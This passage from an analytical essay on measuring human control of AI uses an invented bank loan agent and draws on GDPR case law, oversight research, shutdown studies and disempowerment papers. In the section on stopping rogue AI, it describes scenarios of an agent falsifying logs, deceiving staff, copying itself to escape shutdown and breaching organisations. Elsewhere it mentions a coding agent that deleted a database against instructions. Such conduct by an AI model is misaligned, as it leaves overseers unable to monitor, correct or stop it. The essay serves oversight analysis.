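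If that were right, she could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The most important fact, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so applicants don't have to invoke it.

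The judgment doesn't settle the loan officer's position, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, while the bank runs its own agent and employs the officer who signs. But the court looked at what the lender did with the score, not at who formally took the decision. An assessor can do the same with the officer by measuring the share of the agent's recommended refusals that become refusals. In the earlier example, the agent recommended refusing 200 of 1,000 applicants. An officer who reversed 50 recommendations, half in each direction, refused 175 of the 200 (87.5%). One who reversed ten, again half in each direction, refused 195 (97.5%), and one who reversed none refused all 200.

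Nobody has fixed the percentage at which a bank begins to draw strongly on a recommendation, and Mondaq raises this question. The figure alone also doesn't show whether an officer is careful. The EU's data protection authorities gave a better test in guidelines they adopted in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. So the bank should look at how often officers open the payslips as well as how often they disagree with the recommendation.

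### What the officer can do in practice

Both laws therefore raise the same questions about the officer's working day, and the first is how much authority the officer has. The bank's policy lets any officer refuse to sign any file, but an assessor should check the outcome of each of the last 20 returned files. If a supervisor restored the agent's recommendation in 18 of them, the officers can do little more than delay a decision.

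Time is easier to check. Suppose that opening and comparing all the documents in a file takes 11 minutes, but the quota allows only eight. Then 60 files need 11 hours, and an officer who did the job properly would finish 43 in an eight-hour day. The bank would have to lower the quota, hire more officers or decide openly which files don't need a full reading. If it did none of these, it would still be deciding to leave that choice to each officer as time ran out, but no one at the bank would have to take responsibility for the decision.

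Training should include practice in disagreeing with the agent as well as in operating it. The bank can measure the training's effect by testing officers with planted errors before and after a course. AESIA says that new versions of the model or its data need particular attention. After an upgrade, the officers' knowledge of how the old version failed may be useless.

The consequences of overriding are the hardest part to see, because they rarely appear in a policy. Suppose returning a file adds 20 minutes of paperwork. An officer who returns three a day loses an hour and falls seven or eight files short of the quota. If the bank pays a bonus for meeting the quota, careful officers earn less. Blame can also discourage overriding. If an officer approves a loan against the agent's advice and the borrower defaults, the officer's name is on the file. But no one inside the bank hears about a family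 that goes without a loan because an officer followed bad advice.

An assessor can look for such pressure by comparing officers who caught about the same share of planted errors but returned different numbers of files. If those who returned more got worse appraisals or smaller bonuses, the bank is punishing officers for using authority it says they have. The sample will usually be small, so interviews with officers who have left can help. The assessor can check for the same pressure on whoever holds the stop button, because a manager who once halted the agent for an afternoon over a false alarm, and had to explain the lost business to the board, will wait longer before halting it again.

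### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that rules like these can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. Because the policies are written as if people could, a requirement for human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm then does damage, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who should have caught the mistake.

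For example, the bank could tell its regulator that a human decides every application, and that claim may get the agent approved. The officer would then take the blame for errors that were hard to find because the bank's quota allows only eight minutes per file.

Defenders of the EU AI Act can answer part of this criticism, because the Act doesn't rely on human oversight alone. Article 14 describes oversight as a protection against risks that remain after other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, and adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Article 22 of the GDPR is more open to the criticism, because a human decision can take the bank outside the prohibition altogether, and the incentive Green describes is strongest where a person's sign-off can secure an exemption.

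In the experiments on overseers, results varied a great deal with experience, alerts and screen design, so it is also too strong to conclude that people can't oversee algorithms at all. Testing is needed to find out whether a given officer can catch a given kind of error. This supports much of Green's argument, though, because he wants that evidence before anyone adopts the system, and hardly any of the policies he surveyed required it. Another objection is that removing the officer would leave applicants with no one to hear their side. That is a good reason to have a person handle appeals, but it doesn't show that the same person can usefully sign 60 files a day.

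Green proposes moving from human oversight to what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

The first stage suits the bank well, as its board could refuse to switch the agent on until it had seen the results of a planted-error test. The second is harder to transfer because a bank, unlike a government agency, does not answer to voters. The nearest substitute would be review by the financial regulator, perhaps with applicants' groups taking part. Approval in advance also goes out of date. A test of the agent in March is weak evidence about the model that the supplier installs in September, and a review that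 covers only the first version would give the kind of false reassurance that Green objects to.

### Judgement and control over weapons

Military rules leave the required degree of control even more open. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that commanders can exercise this judgement in deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. The weapon may then select its own targets.

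If the bank adopted the same wording, the manager could cap the size of loans, choose the hours of operation and let the agent refuse applicants by itself. This would arguably satisfy a rule about judgement, but not the demand for meaningful human control over each decision. The directive is stricter about procedure. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, and the military must test them under realistic conditions. This process resembles Green's first stage but doesn't involve the public.

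In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, states meeting at the UN in Geneva told their experts to start drafting international rules. The United States had proposed a slower process that would take five years to reach a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The experts' existing draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes both rival terms and relies on "appropriate" to set the standard. Nobody can test a weapon or a loan agent against that phrase until someone specifies which person decides what, with what information and in how much time.

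### Who can stop a system that its operator cannot

So far, the bank has known where its agent was. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), a Brown University paper, examines what US authorities could do about a system that has escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's electricity quickly. Cutting the power is the last of six responses, each of which can fail.

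| Response | Who carries it out | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | The developer or the organisation using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud company | It holds accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
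| Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force network companies to cut it off | Internet carriers and exchanges | Officials have to reach many companies, and one missed connection is enough |
| Cut the power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and collects payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring detects nothing. The developer of the base model has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

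If no company acted voluntarily, the authorities would probably have to go to court, which takes time. Cutting the power might then achieve nothing, because in two recent events on-site generators and batteries kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. This conclusion applies to moderate emergencies. In a national catastrophe, officials might disregard legal obstacles. If an agent could copy itself elsewhere before a judge could sign an order, cutting the power would probably fail whatever the law allowed.

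Having six responses is less safe than it sounds, because a single cause could defeat the first five. Colgan and colleagues argue that the failures of these five are not independent, since a capable system could bring them about by deceiving staff, falsifying its logs and taking over the computers that would carry the shutdown order. An assessor therefore could not work out how often all five would fail by multiplying their individual failure rates. If each failed one time in ten, that calculation would give only one joint failure in 100,000 emergencies.

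They also criticise current US proposals for covering who should decide to stop a system but not how to stop it. The bank has the opposite problem, because its button works but nobody has the authority to press it. The only response it can make without outside help is to revoke the agent's access to customer files and the letter queue. An assessor should find out who can do that in the middle of the night, and should ring the model supplier's emergency number to check who answers.

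Developers are trying to shorten the chain by removing people from it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt its response system after its agents compromised Hugging Face, and that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures could stop an agent much faster than a manager could, but they also move the decision to whoever sets the threshold for a shutdown. The bank would therefore have to test the automatic stop for false alarms and make sure that a named person could restart the agent.

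### When governments step in

Officials have an easier task when a known company runs the system and can comply. According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, the US Department of Commerce told a large developer in June 2026 to switch off two of its leading models, after signs that users might be able to jailbreak them (get round their safeguards). An order like this uses the developer's own off switch and needs no help from a utility. But their one-sentence account doesn't give the legal basis for the order or the time the developer took to comply, so it isn't enough to judge how strong the power is.

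California's action against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is a clearer example of a power that worked. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

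Waymo needs the state's permission to operate, so California did not have to prove a crime or seize anything. It also helped that one company controlled every car and that anyone on a freeway could see whether it had complied. The state could restrict one use without stopping the others, which made the order easier to issue. But its authority applied only within California, and the nationwide pause was Waymo's decision. The bank's regulator could similarly suspend only automatic refusals for weekly-paid applicants, which would do far less damage to other borrowers than shutting down the agent.

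Authorities can use their legal powers only if they know that something has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". During those months the government could not use whatever powers it had, and if the agent had still been active, a faster legal procedure would have made no difference.

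A regulator's response time therefore runs from the start of the fault. Suppose the bank takes 15 working days to notice the payslip fault and another ten to tell its regulator. The regulator takes two more to order a halt, and the agent stops two seconds after the order. At six wrong refusals a day, 162 applicants get a wrong letter, 60 of them while the bank knows about the fault and the regulator doesn't. The bank can test this part of the chain with a drill in which an assessor reports a realistic fault to the complaints desk and times how long the report takes to reach someone who would have to notify the regulator. The drill ends before the notice is sent.

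### Scoring a country's rules

Researchers have begun to grade national AI rules, and a regulator or a bank might want to cite a good grade as evidence of control. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the EU. It scores each government's laws, strategies and guidance against ordered descriptions, and ties every score to the provision that supports it. It records legal force separately, because a detailed voluntary guide and a binding duty can describe the same conduct with very different consequences for a company that ignores it.

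The method is good at finding gaps, such as the lack of any provision that lets someone suspend a dangerous system, which enforcement can't make up for. Prabhakar and colleagues say they score what the rules provide on paper and don't estimate enforcement or results. Article 14 shows how much these can differ, since its text is complete but its main duties won't bind anyone for another year. The EU could score highly even if a loan officer signed everything and nobody was assigned to use the stop button.

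To measure the effect of a country's rules, an assessor needs records from its regulators. The assessor would ask how many systems each regulator has ordered companies to suspend, how long after the first fault the regulator learned of it, and how many days passed before the system stopped. A regulator that has never given such an order may oversee companies that follow the rules, or it may not be hearing about faults. Sending it a test report would help distinguish between these explanations.

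## Measuring control across a whole society

Suppose 20 banks each run a loan agent. Every bank can prove that its manager can steer and stop the agent and that its officers catch errors in the documents. But all 20 agents use the same model, which underestimates how reliably seasonal workers repay. Nothing in any single file contradicts the agent's recommendation, so even a careful officer signs it.

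Say this fault makes each bank wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants. If the banks made their mistakes independently, the chance that three would all refuse the same creditworthy person would be one in 8,000. If they all make the same mistakes, the chance is one in 20, and the other 17 banks would refuse that person too.

Each bank sees only its own refusals, so none is likely to notice the pattern. A regulator could find it by sending the same creditworthy test applications to every bank and comparing the number that all of them refuse with the number expected if the banks' mistakes were independent. Some overlap is normal because human lenders also relied on the same credit records, so the regulator should also run the comparison on decisions made before the banks had agents.

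### What a group needs to be in control

Chin and colleagues define control as setting and achieving goals. They list four requirements for it: goal setting, a working control loop, requisite variety and goal alignment. They illustrate these mostly with recent cases, some about organisations and some about humanity as a whole.

A company gives up some of its goal setting when it adopts a strategy because an AI system proposed it. Such systems tend to favour goals that are easy to measure over a short period, such as revenue or market share. Chin and colleagues would let AI set operational goals, which people can check soon afterwards, but would limit it to analysis when a board chooses a strategy. For humanity as a whole, they worry about a growing ideology that welcomes AI as humanity's successor. They cite the United Nations' development goals as proof that states can set goals together,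 and think it may be an advantage that the process is slow.

The response to the thinning ozone layer is an example of a control loop that worked for humanity. Scientists detected the thinning, governments banned the chemicals responsible, and the layer gradually began to recover. A group's control loop is weaker when people under time pressure defer to an AI system whose answers they cannot check. An American general, for instance, said in 2025 that he consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions.

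The payments company Klarna lost some of its requisite variety, or range of possible responses. It reported in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff. Klarna cut back hiring, but service in unusual cases got much worse and it had to recruit again. Humanity gets its variety from having many institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in late 2025.

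Goal alignment failed at Starbucks Korea in May 2026. The company launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, an AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan. Seven people were involved in the four-stage approval, and some signed without opening the attachments. However, someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval, so careful reading might not have caught it. At the scale of humanity, Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on its algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they switched back.

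Chin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they show how control can fail but not how often it does. To measure the four requirements, an assessor could look for the following.

| Requirement | In a group, such as a bank or an industry | For humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | How often the board rewrites or rejects objectives that an AI system drafted | How long states take to revise a shared goal |
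| Working control loop | Days from the first harm to its detection, and from there to its correction | The same delays for a harm that crosses borders |
| Requisite variety | What share of unusual cases staff can handle without the AI | How many independently built models essential services use, and how often these make the same mistake |
| Goal alignment | Whether staff bonuses and the agent's targets reward what the organisation says it wants | How far the content that feeds promote differs from what people would choose on reflection |

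Control is much harder to measure across a whole society. As Chin and colleagues acknowledge, humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and its goals emerge from what billions of people do. This makes it hard to say how much control humanity had before AI, let alone how much it has lost.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in six steps that people could lose control of their society even if no human or machine tried to take it from them.

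1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present, but not automatically.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
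5. The systems affect one another. A company can use its economic power to change regulation, for example, and then use the new rules to make more money.
6. If the systems drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. A government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content. That reason becomes much weaker if most of the government's revenue comes from AI companies.

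Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Competition could cause either. If one of 20 banks lets its AI agent decide alone and answers loan applicants in a minute, the other 19 may have to follow, even if all 20 managers would rather keep their loan officers. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, state support for people who no longer earn wages gives them an income but also gives the state more power over them.

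Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, doubts that this would disempower everyone. He argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and that governments can tax any income AI systems earn. The leaders of a few countries and companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them, unless those systems were misaligned. Davidson therefore expects a few people to hold power. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though he describes his notes as very rough.

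This is a good objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but most people could still lose influence. A pensioner whose fund holds shares in all 20 banks owns a small part of each and has no say in whom the banks lend to. Measurements of people's influence would have to count that loss whether the power had passed to machines or to a few executives.

Davidson also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. On the goal-based definition, people who hand over decisions may even remain in control, provided they still get what they want and can change their minds. Whether they can take the decisions back therefore matters more than how many they have handed over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of permanent disempowerment, which requires both a loss of influence and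 the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it.

Davidson also objects that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, so people would have weaker tools for responding. One of the paper's authors, in a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, says the main question is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. AI diplomats might end an arms race between their states, or they might find new ways to threaten each other. Nobody has the evidence to settle this question yet.

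Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out strikes, political movements and other resistance, which have redirected earlier technologies. The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, but they say much more about the pressures than about resistance to them. An assessor should record both. For example, if many borrowers switched to a bank that advertised human decisions, a count of AI decisions would miss this evidence of influence.

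### Grading a loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade losses of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which requires both keeping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

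A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. It then defined three grades.

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is easy to contain. One example is a coding agent that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can eventually do so. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
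- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as with human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

The line between the lowest two grades is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from an American assessment of national risks. Stix and colleagues place each scenario on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, where $1 is 0 and $550 trillion is 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

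The $1.4 billion threshold therefore scores 62. The method's weakness is that it uses the same damage estimate for both severity and persistence. Every scenario gets two equal scores, so the graph's two axes show the same measurement.

Suppose the fault shared by the 20 banks causes 30,000 wrong refusals a year, each costing the applicant £2,000. That is £60 million a year, far below the threshold, so the fault would count as a deviation. But deviations are supposed to be easy to contain, and this one could last for years if the banks have no other model and no staff to decide by hand. Gradual disempowerment might look similar at first, doing little damage in any one year but being hard to reverse. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain.

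An assessor can measure severity and persistence separately. Severity could be the number of people affected, weighted by how badly each is harmed, and persistence could be the time and money needed to stop the harm.

### What people hand over in practice

Arguments about society's future need evidence of what people do now. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had also written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

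The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone. It could distort the person's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to delegate actions that ought to express their own values. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each of these harms. It also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written.

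| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

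In the worst cases, the AI confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy, or wrote whole series of romantic messages that users seemed to send unchanged. The overall rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common over that period. This may be because people came to trust the AI more, or because different people were leaving ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowering potential, but less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. User satisfaction is therefore as unreliable a measure here as it was with the loan officers.

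The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation alone, so it cannot show what people did later. Sharma and colleagues consider their rates of actual harm a probable lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never tell the AI. But classification errors could make the rates too high. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of those given by people, but a one-level error can still confuse "moderate" with "severe". If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%.

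Handing over a task does not always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Their study is good evidence that some people let an AI make personal judgements for them, but it does not measure how much influence people have over their banks or governments.

### Four indicators

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would show how far AI has spread, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that adoption figures do not distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if AI writes all of a programmer's code, the programmer may have either more control over the result or less.

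*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends also testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making, which requires them to keep the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. The following four indicators apply this idea to lending, and a regulator could adapt them to hospitals or welfare offices.

Each bank measures its **time to return to manual work** by switching its agent off for a day and timing how long staff take to reach an acceptable speed and accuracy. The regulator can't just average the results, because the banks may be relying on the same temporary staff. Suppose 20 banks each plan to hire 50 temporary underwriters in an emergency. If only 200 are available nationwide, only four banks can carry out their plans, even though each plan would work by itself.

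**Share of decisions with a human alternative.** If 16 of the 20 banks (all the same size) offer a human decision on request, the share appears to be 80%. But if 13 of those 16 show the reviewer the agent's recommendation first, only three of the 20, or 15%, offer an independent judgement. The regulator should also check how long applicants wait for a human decision, because one that takes six weeks is useless to someone who has to complete a house purchase in four.

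The **cost of switching supplier** includes the new contract, lost business, staff training and repeating all the tests of steering and stopping. The regulator should also ask which model each supplier uses. The 20 banks might have contracts with a dozen suppliers that all rent the same model. Switching between those suppliers would be cheap but would not remove the shared fault.

A high success rate for appeals could mean that appeals work well or that the original decisions were poor, while a low rate could mean that the decisions were sound or that reviewers approve whatever the agent recommended. The regulator can tell these apart by submitting appeals against refusals it knows to be wrong. It should also count the people who never appeal. If 5% of the 30,000 wrongly refused applicants appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the banks correct 1,200 mistakes, or 4% of the total.

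### What to compare, and whose control to count

These figures cannot be compared with figures for the same society without AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there are few external reference points for how well an economy or a state serves people. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* adds that their argument depends on how well institutions serve people today, so a mistake about that would affect the rest of the argument.

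If banks adopt agents at different times, a regulator can make a partial comparison by checking whether appeals or refusals change more at the early adopters than at the other banks. The comparison is imperfect because people refused by the early adopters will apply to the other banks and change their figures too. Once all 20 banks have agents, the comparison is no longer possible, so the regulator has to collect the data before then.

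Slow change is easy to miss if each report compares results only with the previous year's. Suppose the banks' capacity for manual work falls by 5% a year and the regulator investigates any annual fall of more than 10%. It would never investigate, although 40% of the capacity would be gone after ten years. Measuring against a fixed starting year would reveal a fall of more than 10% by the third year. The regulator also needs to keep the definitions the same, because a bank might otherwise start counting a brief glance at the agent's summary as manual review.

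The hardest question is whose goals count. A bank wants profitable loans, an applicant wants a fair decision, and a depositor wants the bank to stay solvent. Chin and colleagues say that control always depends on who has it and at what level, and that a government can strengthen its own control in ways that reduce its people's. If the regulator gained the power to stop all 20 agents at once, it would have more control over the credit market, but each manager would have less control over their bank. Stopping the agents might protect applicants from a shared fault, but it might also leave them with nowhere to borrow until the agents restarted.

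Banks and applicants can also gain or lose control together. A shared fault that nobody notices takes control away from both, and a correction that reaches all 20 agents could restore some to both. A single national score would hide differences between groups, because a large gain for the banks could cancel out a loss for seasonal workers. The regulator should publish the indicators separately for each group. It should also let applicants help decide what to measure, since a bank might never think to count the people who gave up before applying.

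## Combining the results into a judgement

The bank has finished its tests, and its board wants to know whether it can go on using the agent. An assessor can report the degree of control as a level on a single scale, as a profile of several scores, or as the probability that a whole chain of events will succeed. (All the bank's figures are still invented.)

### A single level

The best-known scale comes from research on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation.

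| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job after a person has done all the rest |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options |
| 3 | Also suggests one option, which the person can ignore |
| 4 | Chooses an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | Chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Chooses an action and tells the person early enough to stop it |
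| 7 | Does the whole job, then reports what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell anyone |

The bank's agent is at level 5 because a decision takes effect only when the officer signs it. If refusals went out unless an officer blocked them in time, the agent would be at level 6. Under the current procedure, the agent is at level 5 whether the officer reads every payslip or none, because the scale describes the procedure, not how well people follow it. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reports that Sheridan saw the levels as a rudimentary way to think about people's roles, not as a guideline. Other researchers have criticised the levels for lacking empirical validation.

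*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the idea by separating four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation.

| Function | What happens at the bank | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The agent collects the documents | High |
| Analysing it | The agent works out income and debts | High |
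| Choosing an action | The agent recommends and the officer may disagree | Medium |
| Carrying it out | The letter goes out only after the officer signs | Low |

The payslip fault is in the analysis, which the agent does alone. An assessor who reported only "level 5" would miss this, because that level describes the final decision.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between scales that rank AI agents by how well they perform tasks, by the agent's role and by the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work, and at level 3 a consultant, who gives feedback on the agent's plans. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a signature.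 At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only watch and press an emergency off-switch.

The loan officer is an approver, so the agent is at level 4. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as a level 5 agent. If the officer signs everything, there is therefore almost no meaningful difference between the two levels.

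Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level by first running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding increasing human involvement until it reaches a pass mark. The less help it needs, the higher its level. But this partly measures skill, because an agent that made many mistakes by itself would get a lower level than a better one, even if a bank let both send letters unsupervised.

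*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) avoids this problem by basing its levels on an agent's authority to carry out a task, break it into parts, start it, and change how people and AI work together. The same agent can have different levels for different tasks. The bank's agent may carry out its work and break it into parts, but an applicant has to start the work, and only the manager should be able to change the officer's part in it.

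A level means little unless the assessor also names the scale. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a Level 3 car relies on a human to take over when necessary, but a ship at Level 3 on one maritime scale does not. The car industry has also started using labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because of uncertainty about where Level 3 begins.

### Automation and control on separate axes

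Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a system can have a lot of both automation and human control, and puts them on separate axes. This differs from Sheridan and Verplank's scale, on which more automation always means less human control.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Operating with a surgical robot |
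| Low human control | A clock, a mousetrap, a land mine | An airbag, a pacemaker |

A surgical robot lets a surgeon cut more precisely than by hand. Low human control is acceptable in an airbag because nobody has time to intervene. By contrast, Shneiderman cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of excessive automation. Its flight-control software depended on a single sensor, the manual did not mention it, and pilots had no training in overriding it. Human control can also be excessive, which is why pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

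A system can combine high automation with high human control, often because the two concern different functions. In robotic surgery, for example, the robot steadies the instrument and the surgeon decides where to cut. If the robot also decided where to cut, the surgeon would have less control, although an override could restore some of it. An assessor therefore has to ask which functions people need to control. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) also distinguishes automation from controllability, and treats controllability as important at every level of automation.

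More automation could even give the loan officer more control. Comparing all the documents in a file takes 11 minutes, but the quota allows only eight minutes per file. If displaying each figure next to the document it came from cut the time to six minutes, an officer could check all 60 files in six hours.

### A profile of several scores

Porter and colleagues score a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight axes and plot the scores on a radar chart, which has one spoke for each axis. The scores can form 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, different patterns. The loan agent might score as follows.

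| Axis | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification (working without explicit rules) | 4 | The model learned mostly from unlabelled text |
| Adaptiveness | 2 | The agent has set responses to several known problems, such as a missing payslip |
| Breadth of tasks | 2 | It gathers documents, requests missing ones and makes recommendations |
| Depth of tasks | 3 | Each file takes many steps, some routine and some complex |
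| Diversity of the environment | 3 | There are many kinds of document, with few interactions between them |
| Dynamism of the environment | 1 | Documents and lending rules change slowly |
| Independence from intervention | 1 | The bank intends the agent only to inform the officer's decision |
| Independence from oversight | 3 | The bank intends an officer to check each finished file |

These scores describe the system as the bank intends to use it. Porter and colleagues suggest comparing intended with actual use, and at the bank the two differ. In practice, the officer signs whatever the agent recommends, so the agent directs decisions and its independence from intervention rises to 2. Nobody examines a file until something goes wrong, so its independence from oversight rises to 5, the maximum.

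If a team can't decide between two scores, Porter and colleagues suggest choosing the higher one to avoid underestimating the risk. A higher score does not mean a better result. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the method, and 15 thought it could be useful in their work. The trial assessed only usability and usefulness, not whether two teams would give the same agent the same scores.

The profile also cannot show whether an intervention would succeed. Someone could disconnect the bank's stop button without changing any of the eight scores. Porter and colleagues suggest that regulators and insurers could calculate an overall risk score from the pattern, but this would lose much of the benefit of a profile, because a slow-changing environment could then make up for an officer who had stopped reading.

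Clause 7.3 of the ISO/IEC specification covers levels of controllability. An assessor who assigns one of these levels should quote its definition, because the full text costs 159 Swiss francs and many readers of the assessment won't have a copy.

Any profile can go out of date. In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) argue that fixed levels are increasingly not enough on their own, and propose tracking how decision authority, process autonomy and accountability shift between people and AI. At the bank, a profile drawn up on the first day would have missed the shift in authority from the officer to the agent, which happened over several months without anyone changing the procedure.

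### A chain of probabilities

To find out how often people stop a harmful error, an assessor can multiply conditional probabilities. Each one is the chance that a step succeeds, given that all the earlier steps did:

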